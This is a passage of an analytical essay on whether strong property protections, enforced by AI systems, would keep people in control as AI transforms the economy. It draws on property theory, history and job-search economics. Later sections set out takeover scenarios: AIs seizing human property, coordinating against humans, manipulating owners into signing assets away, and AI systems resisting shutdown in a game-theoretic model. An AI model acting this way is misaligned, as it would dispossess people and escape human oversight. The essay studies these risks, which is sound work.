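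The philosopher Morris Cohen reached a similar view in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927). Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people, but Cohen argued that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings". A property right is a right to exclude others, so someone who owns things that others need can make them do what the owner wants. Cohen's example was Laban in the Bible, who could make Jacob work for him because he had the sole disposal of his daughters and his cattle. Cohen also thought that owners have something like a power to tax. When a court rules that a gas company is entitled to a 6% return, it protects what the company already has and also assigns it part of what other people will produce in future.

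Cohen made an exception for belongings like a toothbrush. He wrote that even the most extreme communist would leave these under their owner's absolute control for the sake of privacy. This resembles the personal-only rule, but the reason is different. A toothbrush gives its owner privacy and no power over anyone, while land and machinery let their owners exclude people from what they need to live. Attachment does not decide the matter for Cohen, who thought the public interest often justly requires people to give up an ancestral home, however deeply they are rooted in it.

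He denied that his comparison of property with sovereignty was an argument against private property, since people will always need some form of government. He thought that any existing form of property has a claim to continue until someone shows that changing it is worth the effort, because possession creates expectations. He wanted the public to judge property law by the standards it would apply to any other government.

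Later scholars have disputed the comparison itself. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, agrees that property and political sovereignty are alternative forms of government, but denies that a society gets more of one simply by having less of the other. For instance, owners who want protection against strangers need considerable help from the state. *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference* argues from a Kantian position that owners and sovereigns are both entitled to tell others what to do, but within different spheres, and that treating them as the same causes confusion.

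Hale and Cohen show most clearly that the power ownership gives varies greatly. A man who sells peanuts for five cents a bag has some power over a hungry customer, but as Hale noted, he could not charge much more while other sellers were nearby. A household with a few months' savings has even less power over anyone. Hale's complaint applies fully to owners who control something that many people need and cannot get elsewhere.

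### Protecting an owner and commanding others

In *Property and Its Relation to Constitutionally Protected Liberty* (1986), the constitutional lawyer C. Edwin Baker took account of this variation by distinguishing six functions of property. Cohen had mentioned an older distinction between property for use and property for power, which he credited to the Austrian jurist Anton Menger. In Baker's account, property lets people use things without interference, secures the resources they need for a decent life, and supports their sense of who they are. It also protects them from exploitation by other people and by the state, and helps to allocate resources through production and exchange. The sixth function, which Baker called sovereignty, lets owners direct other people's behaviour by offering or refusing them resources. He argued that a legislature can restrict this function without violating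 the liberty that a constitution should protect.

Savings of $20,000 mostly secure their owner's basic needs and protect the owner from exploitation. They can pay the rent during a dispute with an employer, but could buy at most a few months of somebody's work. Savings of $20 billion could buy companies and finance election campaigns, and their owner would need only a tiny fraction of the money for protection. Radin's test treats the two balances alike because both are perfectly fungible, even though they serve very different functions in Baker's account.

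A controlling stake in a large company is mainly a source of power over other people. Its owner can choose the directors, who decide whom to hire and which plants to close. The owner could get the same personal security from a much smaller and more varied set of investments. A small shop gives the couple who own it an income, expresses their plans and frees them from needing an employer. It also gives them authority over an assistant, though little if there are other jobs nearby. If the shop is the only pharmacy for 50 miles, they have considerable power over their customers.

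So a designer who wanted to protect owners without entrenching their power over others would draw the line somewhere other than fungibility. One option is to strongly protect a certain amount of each person's fungible wealth, perhaps enough to live on for a year or two, and weakly protect the rest. This fits the earlier result that the first part of a person's savings provides most of the bargaining benefit. It would also answer much of what Hale and Cohen say, because the owners with the most power over others would have the smallest share of their wealth strongly protected.

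But the right to refuse gives owners both protection and command over others, depending on whom they refuse. The couple protect themselves when they turn down a large AI company's offer for their shop, but they exercise power over someone weaker when they turn away a poor customer who cannot pay for medicine. A controlling shareholder can threaten employees with closure, and can use the same votes to block a sale to a company that would replace those employees with machines. Weakening the protection of large holdings therefore removes some command over the weak, along with some of the strongest means people have to resist an AI system. Baker's list does not show which effect is larger.

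### Public projects and taxes

Owners who can refuse to sell can also block something that would benefit many others. Calabresi and Melamed, who defined property rules and liability rules, gave the example of a tract of land divided into 1,000 equal parcels, each with a different owner. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total, to turn the tract into a park. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total, so the park would create $2 million of value. But if enough owners hold out for a larger share of that gain, their demands will exceed $10 million in total and the park won't be created. Under a liability rule, the town could take all the parcels and pay $8,000 for each.

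The holdout problem is a good argument for weak protection, but only of things that a project cannot do without. A family home in the middle of the tract can block the park just as a vacant lot can. Nobody can hold out with a bank balance, because any other money would serve the project equally well. The argument therefore gives no reason to protect savings less than homes, and some reason to protect them more.

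Taxation gives a more direct argument about savings. Suppose a tax authority uses an AI system to work out what each household owes and to order banks to collect from those who do not pay. People who refuse to pay have not consented, so a system that had to protect all fungible wealth strongly would break its rule whenever it collected from them. It would also break the rule by collecting child support from an unwilling parent's account. Cohen's examples of taxes that nobody thinks unjust include a wealthy old bachelor who pays towards other people's children and a person immune to typhoid who pays for sewers. A rule that prevented AI systems from helping to collect such taxes looks badly designed.

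The rule is hard to defend by treating voting as consent to taxes, because someone who voted against a tax did not consent to it in the way that a seller consents to a sale. And if a majority's vote counted as everyone's consent, strong protection would permit anything a majority passed.

It is better to admit the exception and limit who can use it. An AI system could help administer a tax that a legislature has set in advance for everyone in the same position, provided that a public official answers for the assessment, the taxpayer can challenge it in court, and the money goes to the treasury. The system could never decide for itself that a household's savings would do more good elsewhere. Similar conditions could apply to court orders for child support and other debts. Existing law already distinguishes the state from private buyers in this way, and Cohen supports the distinction. He called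 it a fallacy to think that the community's rights against an owner are no better than a neighbour's, and a company that runs an AI system is in the neighbour's position.

This reply is compatible with most of what the defenders of weaker protection want. Radin wanted the law to favour tenants over landlords, Rawls wanted societies to be free to choose how to organise production, and Hale wanted statesmen to consider redistributing bargaining power. A legislature could do all of this without AI systems having their own power to take fungible wealth. The personal-only rule gives AI systems that power, so these writers support the rule less than they first appear to.

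The reply doesn't rule out a lawful, general tax that takes nearly everything. Epstein noted that American courts would strike down a law that set the rent of every flat at $1 a month, and Iacobucci replied that whether a law is confiscatory is a matter of degree. The same is true of taxes, so a designer would have to choose a limit or let AI systems enforce a 95% levy on all savings. The exception also depends on a legislature that answers to the people it taxes, but a government controlled by a few companies could pass a general tax as easily as any other.

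It is also hard to say which measures count as takings. Rent control shifts part of a building's value to the tenants, though it moves no money out of the landlord's account. Epstein calls this a taking. The philosopher Lawrence Becker replied that ownership has always been conditional, so a landlord never had a right to be free from such rules. An AI system that had to permit regulation and refuse takings would have to answer a question on which legal scholars still disagree.

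### Savings in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union came closer than most states to protecting belongings while refusing to let people own productive assets. Article 10 of its 1936 constitution protected citizens' personal ownership of their savings, houses, household goods and income from work, and their right to inherit them. The state owned the land, factories, mines and banks. Peasants and craftsmen could run small businesses only if they did not exploit other people's labour. The 1977 constitution kept much the same division.

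The Soviet constitution protected savings, which are fungible, so it did not follow the personal-only rule and drew a line closer to Cohen's. A Soviet citizen could use money in the savings bank to buy a refrigerator but could not lawfully buy a factory, so savings gave their owner some security but very little power over others.

The constitutional protection constrained the state only loosely. When the government replaced the currency in December 1947, it gave one new rouble for every ten old ones held in cash. It converted savings deposits of up to 3,000 roubles at full value but reduced larger ones.

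The greater loss came after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Russian government freed most prices on 2 January 1992, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold over the year. The bank still owed a household that began the year with 10,000 roubles the full amount in December, but, leaving interest aside, that money could buy only what about 385 roubles would have bought a year earlier. Many families who rented flats from the state did better with their housing than with their money, because a 1991 law let them take ownership for free.

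The loss of Russian savings gives limited support to defenders of strong protection for all wealth, who could argue that savings are not enough without private ownership of businesses and shares. Soviet citizens could not lawfully own the kinds of asset whose prices might have risen with the rest, so they had few ways to protect themselves. But inflation also wiped out savings in Germany in 1923, where people were free to own businesses and shares. Part of the Russian loss had also happened before 1992. The state had kept official prices low while shops ran short of goods, and many households had saved partly because there was little to buy.

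The Soviet case also cannot show how owning productive assets would have affected people's bargaining power, because one country's history cannot separate two possible causes of their weakness. Hayek would say Soviet citizens had little leverage over the state because it was almost the only employer and supplier. But it was also a one-party state with a secret police, so refusing its demands would have been dangerous even for someone with a private fortune.

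The case does show a gap in strong protection when it is treated as a rule about consent. In 1992, people's savings lost most of their purchasing power, although nobody had taken a rouble out of their accounts. An AI system that advised on prices or the money supply could have contributed to that loss while getting the owner's consent for every withdrawal.

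## The case that ownership will not keep people in control

Some AI safety researchers expect owners of every kind of wealth to experience a milder version of what happened to Russian savers in 1992. They think people could keep all their property, and even grow much richer, while AI systems came to own or direct most of the economy. Other critics expect powerful AI systems to take what people own, whatever rule a designer had chosen. Both groups doubt that strong property protections would keep people in control, but they disagree about whether AI systems would obey them.

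### How owners could lose their share

The kinds of property that matter most change as an economy changes. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland. A century later it also included factories, mines and railways. These could earn far more, and a successful owner could multiply them in a way that no landlord could multiply fields. AI could bring a similar change. Computing power and AI models are already valuable, and the most valuable assets of a later economy may not have been invented yet. People who own nearly everything today could therefore end up with property that matters much less than it once did.

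An index fund, the usual way to own a slice of everything, can leave savers with a shrinking share of the total even as their investments grow. The fund buys shares in every company on a list, so its investors don't have to guess which ones will do well, but the lists consist mainly of large companies that anyone can already buy. In a period of rapid change, much of the growth comes from young private companies, which ordinary savers can reach only through a chain of intermediaries, if at all. Suppose existing companies are worth 100 and triple in value, while new companies grow from nothing to 700. A household that owned 1% of every existing company would be three times as rich but would own 0.3% of the total. It could buy into the new companies once they were listed, but by then it would have to pay for the growth it had missed.

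Owners can also lose ground because they don't capture all the value their capital makes possible. When a landlord and a tenant farmer both know what a field yields, the landlord can charge nearly everything above what the tenant needs to live. But if a factory owner wants the same field, only the factory owner knows what the factory would earn there. If it would earn 50 and other landlords offer similar fields for 12, the factory owner pays 12 and keeps 38. AI agents that traded on their own account could build up capital in the same way, even if people owned everything at the start.

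How much this matters depends on the size of the leak. Suppose AI agents receive a fraction ℓ of the growth on people's capital and reinvest all of it at the same rate of return. Once the whole economy has grown by a factor of F:

people's share = F^(−ℓ)

After the economy has grown a thousandfold, people still own 93% of it if the leak is 1%, 50% if it is 10%, and about 3% if it is 50%. Even in the last case, they are 32 times as rich as when they started. So a small leak does not soon dilute the original owners to almost nothing. But the leak could be large, because founders and employees of successful companies often keep a large part of the value they create, and AI agents with rare abilities might do the same.

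Spending has a similar effect once AI agents own something. Suppose people own 90 and AI agents own 10, and both earn the same rate of return. People spend half of their returns and reinvest the rest, while the agents reinvest everything. By the time the agents' holdings reach 1,000, people's holdings will have grown to only 900, less than half of the total, even though nobody has taken anyone's property. This would be hard to avoid if people had no wages and lived on their capital.

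Wealth can pass from people to AI systems only if those systems can own things. Under present law, AI systems are property, and the money they earn belongs to the companies that run them. If that continued, the gains would go to those companies' shareholders, who are people. Most households could still lose their share, but to other people. And if people had AI systems that reliably worked in their interest, they would no longer know less than the agents they dealt with. In the Industrial Revolution, this would have been like giving each landowner a loyal staff of engineers and industrialists in proportion to the landowner's wealth.

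Even owners who kept their whole share might not keep control. Shareholders elect directors, but managers know far more about the business, and someone who holds small stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers that worked faster than shareholders could follow would widen this gap in knowledge. Shareholders would still receive dividends and could still vote, but they would not know enough to judge what they were voting on.

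### What happened to the landowners

Landed aristocrats are the standard historical comparison. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, and factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment. If owning capital were enough to keep a class in control, the aristocrats should have kept control.

According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880. But other kinds of wealth were growing faster, and farmland fell from more than half of Britain's national wealth in 1700 to less than a tenth by the First World War. Cheap imported grain pushed rents down from the 1870s, Parliament introduced a new estate duty in 1894, and the House of Lords lost its power to veto legislation in 1911.

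An obvious objection is that the heirs of these families are often still rich, and there is good evidence that old wealth lasts. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, the economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins (2015) used probate records to follow families with rare surnames over five generations. They estimated that a family's wealth advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrinks by only about 25% to 30% per generation. At 30%, a family with ten times the typical wealth would still have about one and a half times the typical wealth five generations later. However, their rich families included merchants and bankers, and early probate valuations left out land, so the records are a better guide to wealthy families in general than to aristocrats.

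A family can stay wealthy for generations and still lose much of its influence. A duke's great-grandson can be rich but no longer appoint the local member of Parliament or decide whether a railway may cross the county. Counting only the families that still have titles and estates would also overstate how well landowners did, because it leaves out the many smaller landowners who sold their land. The families that did best often owned land that the new economy happened to need, such as the Grosvenors, who owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia.

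The comparison is less useful as evidence about markets alone, because voters and legislators caused part of the aristocracy's decline through taxes and constitutional reform. They had the power to do so partly because industry depended on their work. The comparison also understates one of the dangers. A landowner's children could become engineers, marry industrialists or take salaried jobs, so families could move into the class that was replacing them. People could not become AI systems without technology that does not exist.

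### When a smaller share leads to poverty

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why a rich country's citizens should care whether they own 90% of its economy or 3%, even if they live well either way. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs in a wealthy economy.

The argument starts from the claim that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on them. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received around 60% of its income for over a century. People also steer the economy deliberately through boycotts, strikes and their choice of jobs. If AI systems replaced workers, households would no longer earn wages, and strikes would have no effect. People could still live on investments or public payments, but companies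 would increasingly sell to AI systems and the businesses that run them. Most economic activity might eventually serve purposes that people neither chose nor understood.

A falling share can then turn into absolute hardship because some things remain scarce. Suppose a household's income triples from $50,000 to $150,000, but AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until the household's food, housing and heating rise from $20,000 to $200,000. Software and entertainment might be almost free, but the household could not afford to eat and stay warm. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies might stop maintaining supply chains for goods that people use if human customers became a small enough part of the market.

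In this scenario, a fixed pension or a bank balance would lose most of its value, while land, power stations and shares in the companies that own them would rise in value along with prices. The personal-only rule would let the couple with the shop keep their house, which would spare them rent but not the cost of food and electricity. It would also let an AI system take their shares in an energy company at the market price before most of the rise, leaving them with cash. Strong protection would let them keep those shares, the only thing they own that could pay their bills.

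But strong protection would not stop owners from selling too early, because they might be as slow as the landowners were to see which assets were about to matter. The paper describes how these things could happen but does not estimate how likely they are.

### States and companies that do not need people

Property needs a state to protect it, and AI could change governments' incentives. Since the Industrial Revolution, a government that wanted a strong country has generally needed skilled workers, prosperous consumers and scientists with some freedom to think. Competition between states therefore rewarded governments that educated their people and gave them a reason to cooperate. If AI systems could do the work, fight wars and run offices, a government could neglect its people without becoming weaker, and might even gain by spending less on them and more on machines.

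Kulveit and colleagues draw some evidence from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments tend to be less accountable because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking the public for anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. They also warn that a public income for everyone would not solve the problem, since people who had lost their economic influence over the state would now depend on it for their living.

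Companies need employees, and good ones are hard to find, hard to judge and sometimes unwilling to work for money alone. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. If anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of the best engineer, money would buy results much more reliably. Capital would become more powerful as labour became less so. This is a reason to care who owns capital, and it makes the prospects of people who own none look worse.

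Two counterexamples are retired people, who do little paid work yet receive large transfers in most rich democracies, and Norway, which has enormous oil revenues and a responsive government. But retired people have votes and working children, and most workers expect to retire one day and want the system to continue. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the need for people's labour, at least while most of the population still works, but nobody has yet seen this happen in a country where almost no one works.

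If private wealth replaced labour as the thing a government needs from its people, they would have less leverage over it, even if it took exactly as much from shareholders as it had from workers. A tax on AI companies would still be a tax on citizens if households owned most of the shares, but shares are recorded claims, so the government would only have to instruct the broker to collect it. Workers who resent a government can work less, hide their earnings or leave, and it cannot force them to be inventive.

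### Whether AI systems would honour property

All this assumes that AI systems and the people who run them follow the law. The more pessimistic critics think they would not. In their view, property rights are entries in official records and hold only while someone is able and willing to enforce them.

Imagine that a chief executive has an AI system more capable than any government and has made it loyal to him alone. If the board votes to dismiss him, the vote is legally valid, but nobody can make him leave. The shareholders who elected the board are in the same position. Now suppose the system has no human master and has goals of its own. It can honour the claims of people who may one day replace it, or it can keep the resources for itself, and it is not obvious why it would choose to honour them. (It might also get owners to sign everything away, which would spare it the trouble of breaking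 the law.)

A benevolent system might not respect existing property either. If it cared about everyone's welfare equally, it would have little reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it became powerful. People who expect their shares in AI companies to make them permanently rich are relying on the system being neither hostile nor egalitarian.

Developers already train AI systems to follow the law and their operators' instructions. One reply to the argument from force is that if this training still worked on much more capable systems, property could survive because nobody had replaced it. This reply depends on the training, and so does any rule about boundaries. A designer who writes a personal-only rule or a rule of strong protection is trying to make a system respect property even when nobody could force it to. The argument from force shows that a law that nobody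 can enforce would not be enough, but it does not show that the designer must fail.

### AIs with property of their own

A different reply is to give AI systems a selfish reason to respect human property, so that less depends on making their values benign. The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for relying on law in this way in a 2009 essay. The philosopher David Chalmers ideally wanted proof that AI systems and all their successors would keep certain benign values. *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts under which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties.

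Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, develops the idea furthest. He proposes that AI systems with stable goals should be able to earn wages, make contracts and own things such as shares and land. They would then have something to lose if property became insecure. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.)

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because seizing Alaskans' property would make owners in other states fear they were next, and people who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing. He expects AIs that own property to reason the same way about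 seizing property from humans, even when humans do no useful work and live entirely on their investments.

Guive Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' policy of War Communism as evidence that seizures are ruinous. Between 1918 and 1921, they nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned grain. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war after losing a world war, so these figures don't isolate the damage done by the seizures. They also concern property taken from people whose work the economy needed.

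Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, based his main objection on that difference. Property rights are useful because they encourage productive people to produce. Humans who produced nothing would not need that encouragement, so AIs could take their property and leave productive AIs alone. The productive AIs might see this as a clear distinction and trust that their own property was safe.

Assadi answered that they would not expect to stay on that side. Suppose there are weak, middling and strong AIs. The weak ones do useful work today, but better models will eventually make them obsolete, and they will then live on their savings as the humans do. A rule that the useless may be robbed would threaten them too. The strongest AIs might not fear this, but they would still need the others. If they do 60% of the work and the weaker AIs do 40%, a seizure could provoke something like a general strike,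 or at least make the weaker AIs demand more for their work.

Filan pointed out that AIs can copy themselves, so the strongest might prefer to seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could deter this by threatening to destroy the computers, and that an economy would always need small, cheap models for repetitive work. Both treated these as open questions. Filan also noted that humans kill pigs without worrying about the example they set for AIs. Assadi replied that pigs do not respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about the precedent, whereas AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs are coming. He may be right, but Filan observed that most people who think about AI every day still eat meat.

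Whether fear of the precedent would deter AIs from seizing people's property depends partly on how much AIs already own. Suppose a coalition of AIs owns half of all wealth and could seize the rest at no direct cost. If it cared only about expected wealth, it would double its holdings unless doing so created at least a 50% chance of losing everything later. If it already owned 98%, it would gain only about 2%, so a 2% chance of losing everything would deter it. AIs could therefore have less reason to seize people's property as people's share shrinks, though seizing it could also become easier. The calculation also understates the temptation if people hold land or energy that AIs badly need and cannot buy.

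Even if each AI is unlikely to seize property, the chance that at least one will could be substantial. Filan suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of seizing something, and that property rights would be hard to restore once anyone had broken them. If 100 AIs each independently had that chance, the probability of at least one seizure would be 39%. Assadi hoped the AIs would police one another, because each would have an interest in stopping the first thief.

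### Assadi's conditions

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined. Such a system would not need the existing economy, and no other powerful agents would exist to draw conclusions from what it did to humans. His argument therefore requires a slow takeoff, in which AI systems become more capable gradually and spend a long period working alongside people under the same laws.

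The fast alternative would come from AI systems improving their own software. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, and progress slows down if r is below 1. Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that r was above 1 in recent years, but those years also brought far more chips and data, which could not grow as fast during a rapid burst of software progress. He puts the chance of self-accelerating software progress at 5–10%, a personal judgement based on estimates he calls extremely noisy.

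Assadi's argument also assumes that AIs can't coordinate perfectly. If they could, they could take human property and agree never to take each other's. Assadi argues that intelligence alone wouldn't make this agreement possible. Rational parties can fail to agree because each has private information that it can't safely reveal, or because none can bind its future self. AIs could show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret even with full access. They could jointly build a system to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. These are good reasons to doubt perfect coordination, but a seizure might require much less, since a coalition only has to hold together long enough to succeed.

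Both conditions concern how AIs relate to one another, and Assadi does not think humans must match their abilities. Amazon understands corporate law and logistics far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not seize his stall. Assadi attributes this to both having developed under the same system of property. But there are two simpler explanations: the stall is worth almost nothing to Amazon, and courts and police protect it. The example does not show which explanation is correct.

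### Conquest and removal

Critics often cite cases in which technologically stronger societies took everything from weaker ones. Assadi replies that total expropriation was rare. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. But the Aztec case also supports the critics, who expect a similar outcome for humanity. The Spanish took the gold and the government, and the Aztecs lost control of their country even though a few families kept estates and titles.

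Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything made sense for the conqueror. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by his account its small population had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. He argues that the settlers could not negotiate with the Tasmanians because they had no authorities to negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them in a brief war, and the government removed most of the survivors to a smaller island. He concludes that AIs would be most likely to do the same if a sharply separate and far more powerful AI society suddenly confronted a human one.

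Assadi's account of the Tasmanians is open to dispute, and he acknowledges disagreement about which skills they had lost. The government did negotiate with them. In the early 1830s its agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded several groups to leave, partly with promises that the government did not keep. Tasmanian Aboriginal people still live on the island. If the two sides could negotiate, the lack of any penalty for breaking promises explains more of what happened than Assadi suggests, and the difference in technology explains less.

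The removal of American Indians is a harder case for Assadi. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to adopt intensive farming so that they would need much less land and give up the rest. The Cherokee adopted new ways of farming and a government modelled on the American one. Andrew Jackson then abandoned Jefferson's policy, and the United States forced the Cherokee and other tribes to move west. Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even in selfish terms, because it taught tribes farther west not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly, and that rational AIs would therefore avoid it.

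But the Cherokee had done roughly what he recommends. They had entered treaties, adapted to the stronger society's economy and relied on its law, and in 1832 the Supreme Court upheld their rights against Georgia. They still lost their land to settlers, whom the president would not stop. This damaged American credibility, but only later, and the damage fell largely on other people. The case suggests that fear of a bad precedent is weak protection when those who gain from a seizure are not the ones who suffer the consequences. Jefferson's gentler plan would also have taken most of the land, through what Assadi described on AXRP as semi-coerced sales. Assadi thought this plan was economically rational.

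Assadi does not claim his proposal would make people safe. In the interview, he estimated the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at around 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. In either case, he expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. His proposal would probably make that happen sooner, since it creates independent AI owners to whom value could pass. People would give up some of their share in return for a better chance of keeping the rest.

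### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, but for a different reason. They model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma. A company has an incentive to switch off or reprogram an AI system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has an incentive to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off if neither did.

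A made-up example shows how trade could change this. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves it with 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose that peace also lets them trade, which gives each side another 4. Keeping the peace with a peaceful partner now yields 7 and attacking it yields 5, so peace is stable. Mutual attack is still stable too, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

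Salib and Goldstein argue that promising not to shut AIs down would work less well than making contracts with them. Humans could not credibly commit to keeping the promise, and it would benefit AIs only at humans' expense. A contract benefits both sides, and many small contracts together create a future that neither side wants to destroy.

Salib and Goldstein's argument needs people to have something that AIs want to buy. They think human labour could keep some value even after AIs become better at every task, because of comparative advantage. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour on research would rather pay a person $20 for an hour of repairs than do the repairs itself. This works while AI time is scarce. If running another copy cost $2 an hour and the copy could do the same repairs in the same time, no AI would pay the person more than $2.

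Savings and shares cannot easily replace labour in this model. An AI that destroyed human society would lose all future human work, but it could seize land, computers and factories and keep using them. Human property therefore increases both the gains from trade and the reward for attacking. This is the main difference from Assadi, who assumes that humans may have no useful work to offer and relies on the AIs' fear for their own property. If he is wrong about that fear, neither argument gives much reason to think that people who own property but cannot offer useful work would be safe.

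Others place more hope in the early years, when people still own the factories, power plants and computing centres. An AI-run company that wanted to grow quickly could lease these far sooner than it could build its own. If the taxes and rules were bearable, companies that stayed within human law would outgrow any that left. By the time they no longer needed human assets, they might depend on human law for their dealings with one another. But by then the law might have dropped the clauses that favoured people, while still protecting AI companies from each other. Few if any groups have kept their political power after losing all their economic importance, and the European aristocracy is not an example of one that did.

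### What strong protection could still do

If AI systems ignored every rule, strong protection for savings and shares would be useless, but so would strong protection for homes, wedding rings and bodies. The argument from force is therefore no reason to prefer a rule that protects only personal property over a broader one. It is a reason to work on making AI systems follow any rule at all, and a reason for owners not to treat a share certificate as a guarantee.

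If AI systems did follow their rules, strong protection of property would not be enough to keep people in control, but it would still help. It could not stop new kinds of wealth from overtaking old ones or make a government need its citizens. But it could let people hold on to growing assets that an AI system could buy out early if protection were weak. A modest reserve provides most of the bargaining benefit of savings, so even people with a tiny share of the economy could gain a good deal from keeping that share.

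If Assadi's argument is right, it counts directly against the personal-only rule. Almost everything an AI owned would be fungible, since it would be money, shares, land or computers held for use or profit. AIs would then have almost no strongly protected property, and so little stake in a system that was supposed to make them respect other people's property. The rule would also make it normal for AI systems to take fungible wealth whenever the reason seemed good enough, and Assadi wants them to fear that precedent.

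Strong property protection would probably matter most during a transition in which people still own most assets, AI systems differ in ability, and AI companies need land, power and money they lack. Owners could then refuse to sell or lend except on terms that would outlast their leverage, such as lasting shares in new companies. Being able to refuse would give them much less bargaining power once nobody needed what they owned.

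## Evidence that savings, shares and businesses give people leverage

Nobody has yet observed an economy in which most people own wealth and almost nobody works. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who lost their jobs, wives who gained property of their own, small shareholders, and residents of two farm towns in California. The evidence is best for savings, because severance pay rules have given money to some workers but not to others who were nearly identical. The evidence on shares is mostly about votes and lawsuits, and much of the research on businesses grew out of a single comparison.

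### Savings and the search for work

Workers who lose their jobs can take the first offer or hold out for a better one, but holding out costs money. If savings give workers leverage over employers, people with more cash should search longer and end up with better jobs. Researchers have found longer searches in several countries, but not always better jobs.

*Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (Card, Chetty and Weber, 2007) studied more than half a million people who had lost their jobs in Austria. The law there required employers to pay two months' earnings in severance to workers they dismissed after at least three years of service, but nothing to those with slightly less. A worker with 37 months of service is probably much like one with 35, so a sharp difference in how they look for work should come from the money. The payment reduced the rate at which people found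 new jobs by about 8% to 12%, but it had little or no effect on the quality of the jobs they eventually took, measured by wages or by how long the jobs lasted.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that savings get people better terms. One possible explanation is that workers had little to gain by waiting, because collective agreements set minimum pay for nearly every Austrian job. Some people may also have spent the time resting or looking after children, which could be worth a lot to them without raising their later pay. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and they concern only two months' money. They are good evidence that cash lets people refuse an offer, but no evidence that refusing gets them a better one.

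Norway had a similar threshold, based on age. *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (2012) compares workers just old enough to qualify for severance pay, at 50, with workers just too young. A payment worth 1.2 months' earnings at the median reduced the share of people back in work after a year by seven percentage points. The effect was substantial for workers with below-median wealth and small or absent for richer ones, who could presumably afford to wait anyway. This fits the earlier bargaining calculation, in which the first part of a person's savings provided most of the benefit. However, being out of work a year later is not clearly a good outcome, and some workers in their fifties may have been gradually retiring.

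The best evidence that waiting can benefit job seekers comes from the United States and concerns credit. *How Credit Constraints Impact Job Finding Rates, Sorting, and Aggregate Output* (Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole, 2024) links credit reports to employment records for 217,000 people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2002 and 2006. On average, these workers could borrow about 29% of a year's earnings on credit cards and similar accounts they already had. Lenders give high limits to people with good prospects, which would bias a simple comparison of people with high and low limits. The paper therefore uses the age of each person's oldest card account. Lenders tend to raise limits as accounts get older, so two people of the same age with similar careers can have different limits because one opened an account earlier.

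Being able to borrow an extra 10% of their previous annual earnings lengthened workers' job searches by 0.33 weeks. Among those who then held a job throughout the following year, it raised earnings by 1.85% of their old pay. For someone who had earned $45,000, an extra $4,500 of credit therefore meant about $830 more in earnings that year. These workers were also about 1.5 percentage points more likely to join a firm in the top quarter for average pay. Because searches lengthened by only about two days, the credit probably changed which jobs people tried for more than how long they held out. In the researchers' model, too, workers with something to fall back on apply for better jobs that are harder to get.

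People who had already used much of their credit responded about four times as strongly as people who had used little, which again suggests that money matters most to those who are short of it. The 1.85% figure leaves out people who had not found steady work, and it falls to 1.1% when Herkenhoff and colleagues include them. Their method also assumes that people who open a card account early do not differ in other ways that help them find good jobs, such as being better organised. Credit is an imperfect stand-in for savings, because borrowers have to repay it. Herkenhoff and colleagues estimate that a dollar of credit has about half the effect of a dollar of unemployment benefit, so a dollar of savings might also have a larger effect than a dollar of credit.

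A Danish study by He and le Maire found that employment fell and earnings rose when home equity loans became easier to get in the 1990s. Homeowners could use their houses to support a longer job search, but only by turning part of the value into money, and the personal-only rule would protect that money weakly.

### Property inside marriage

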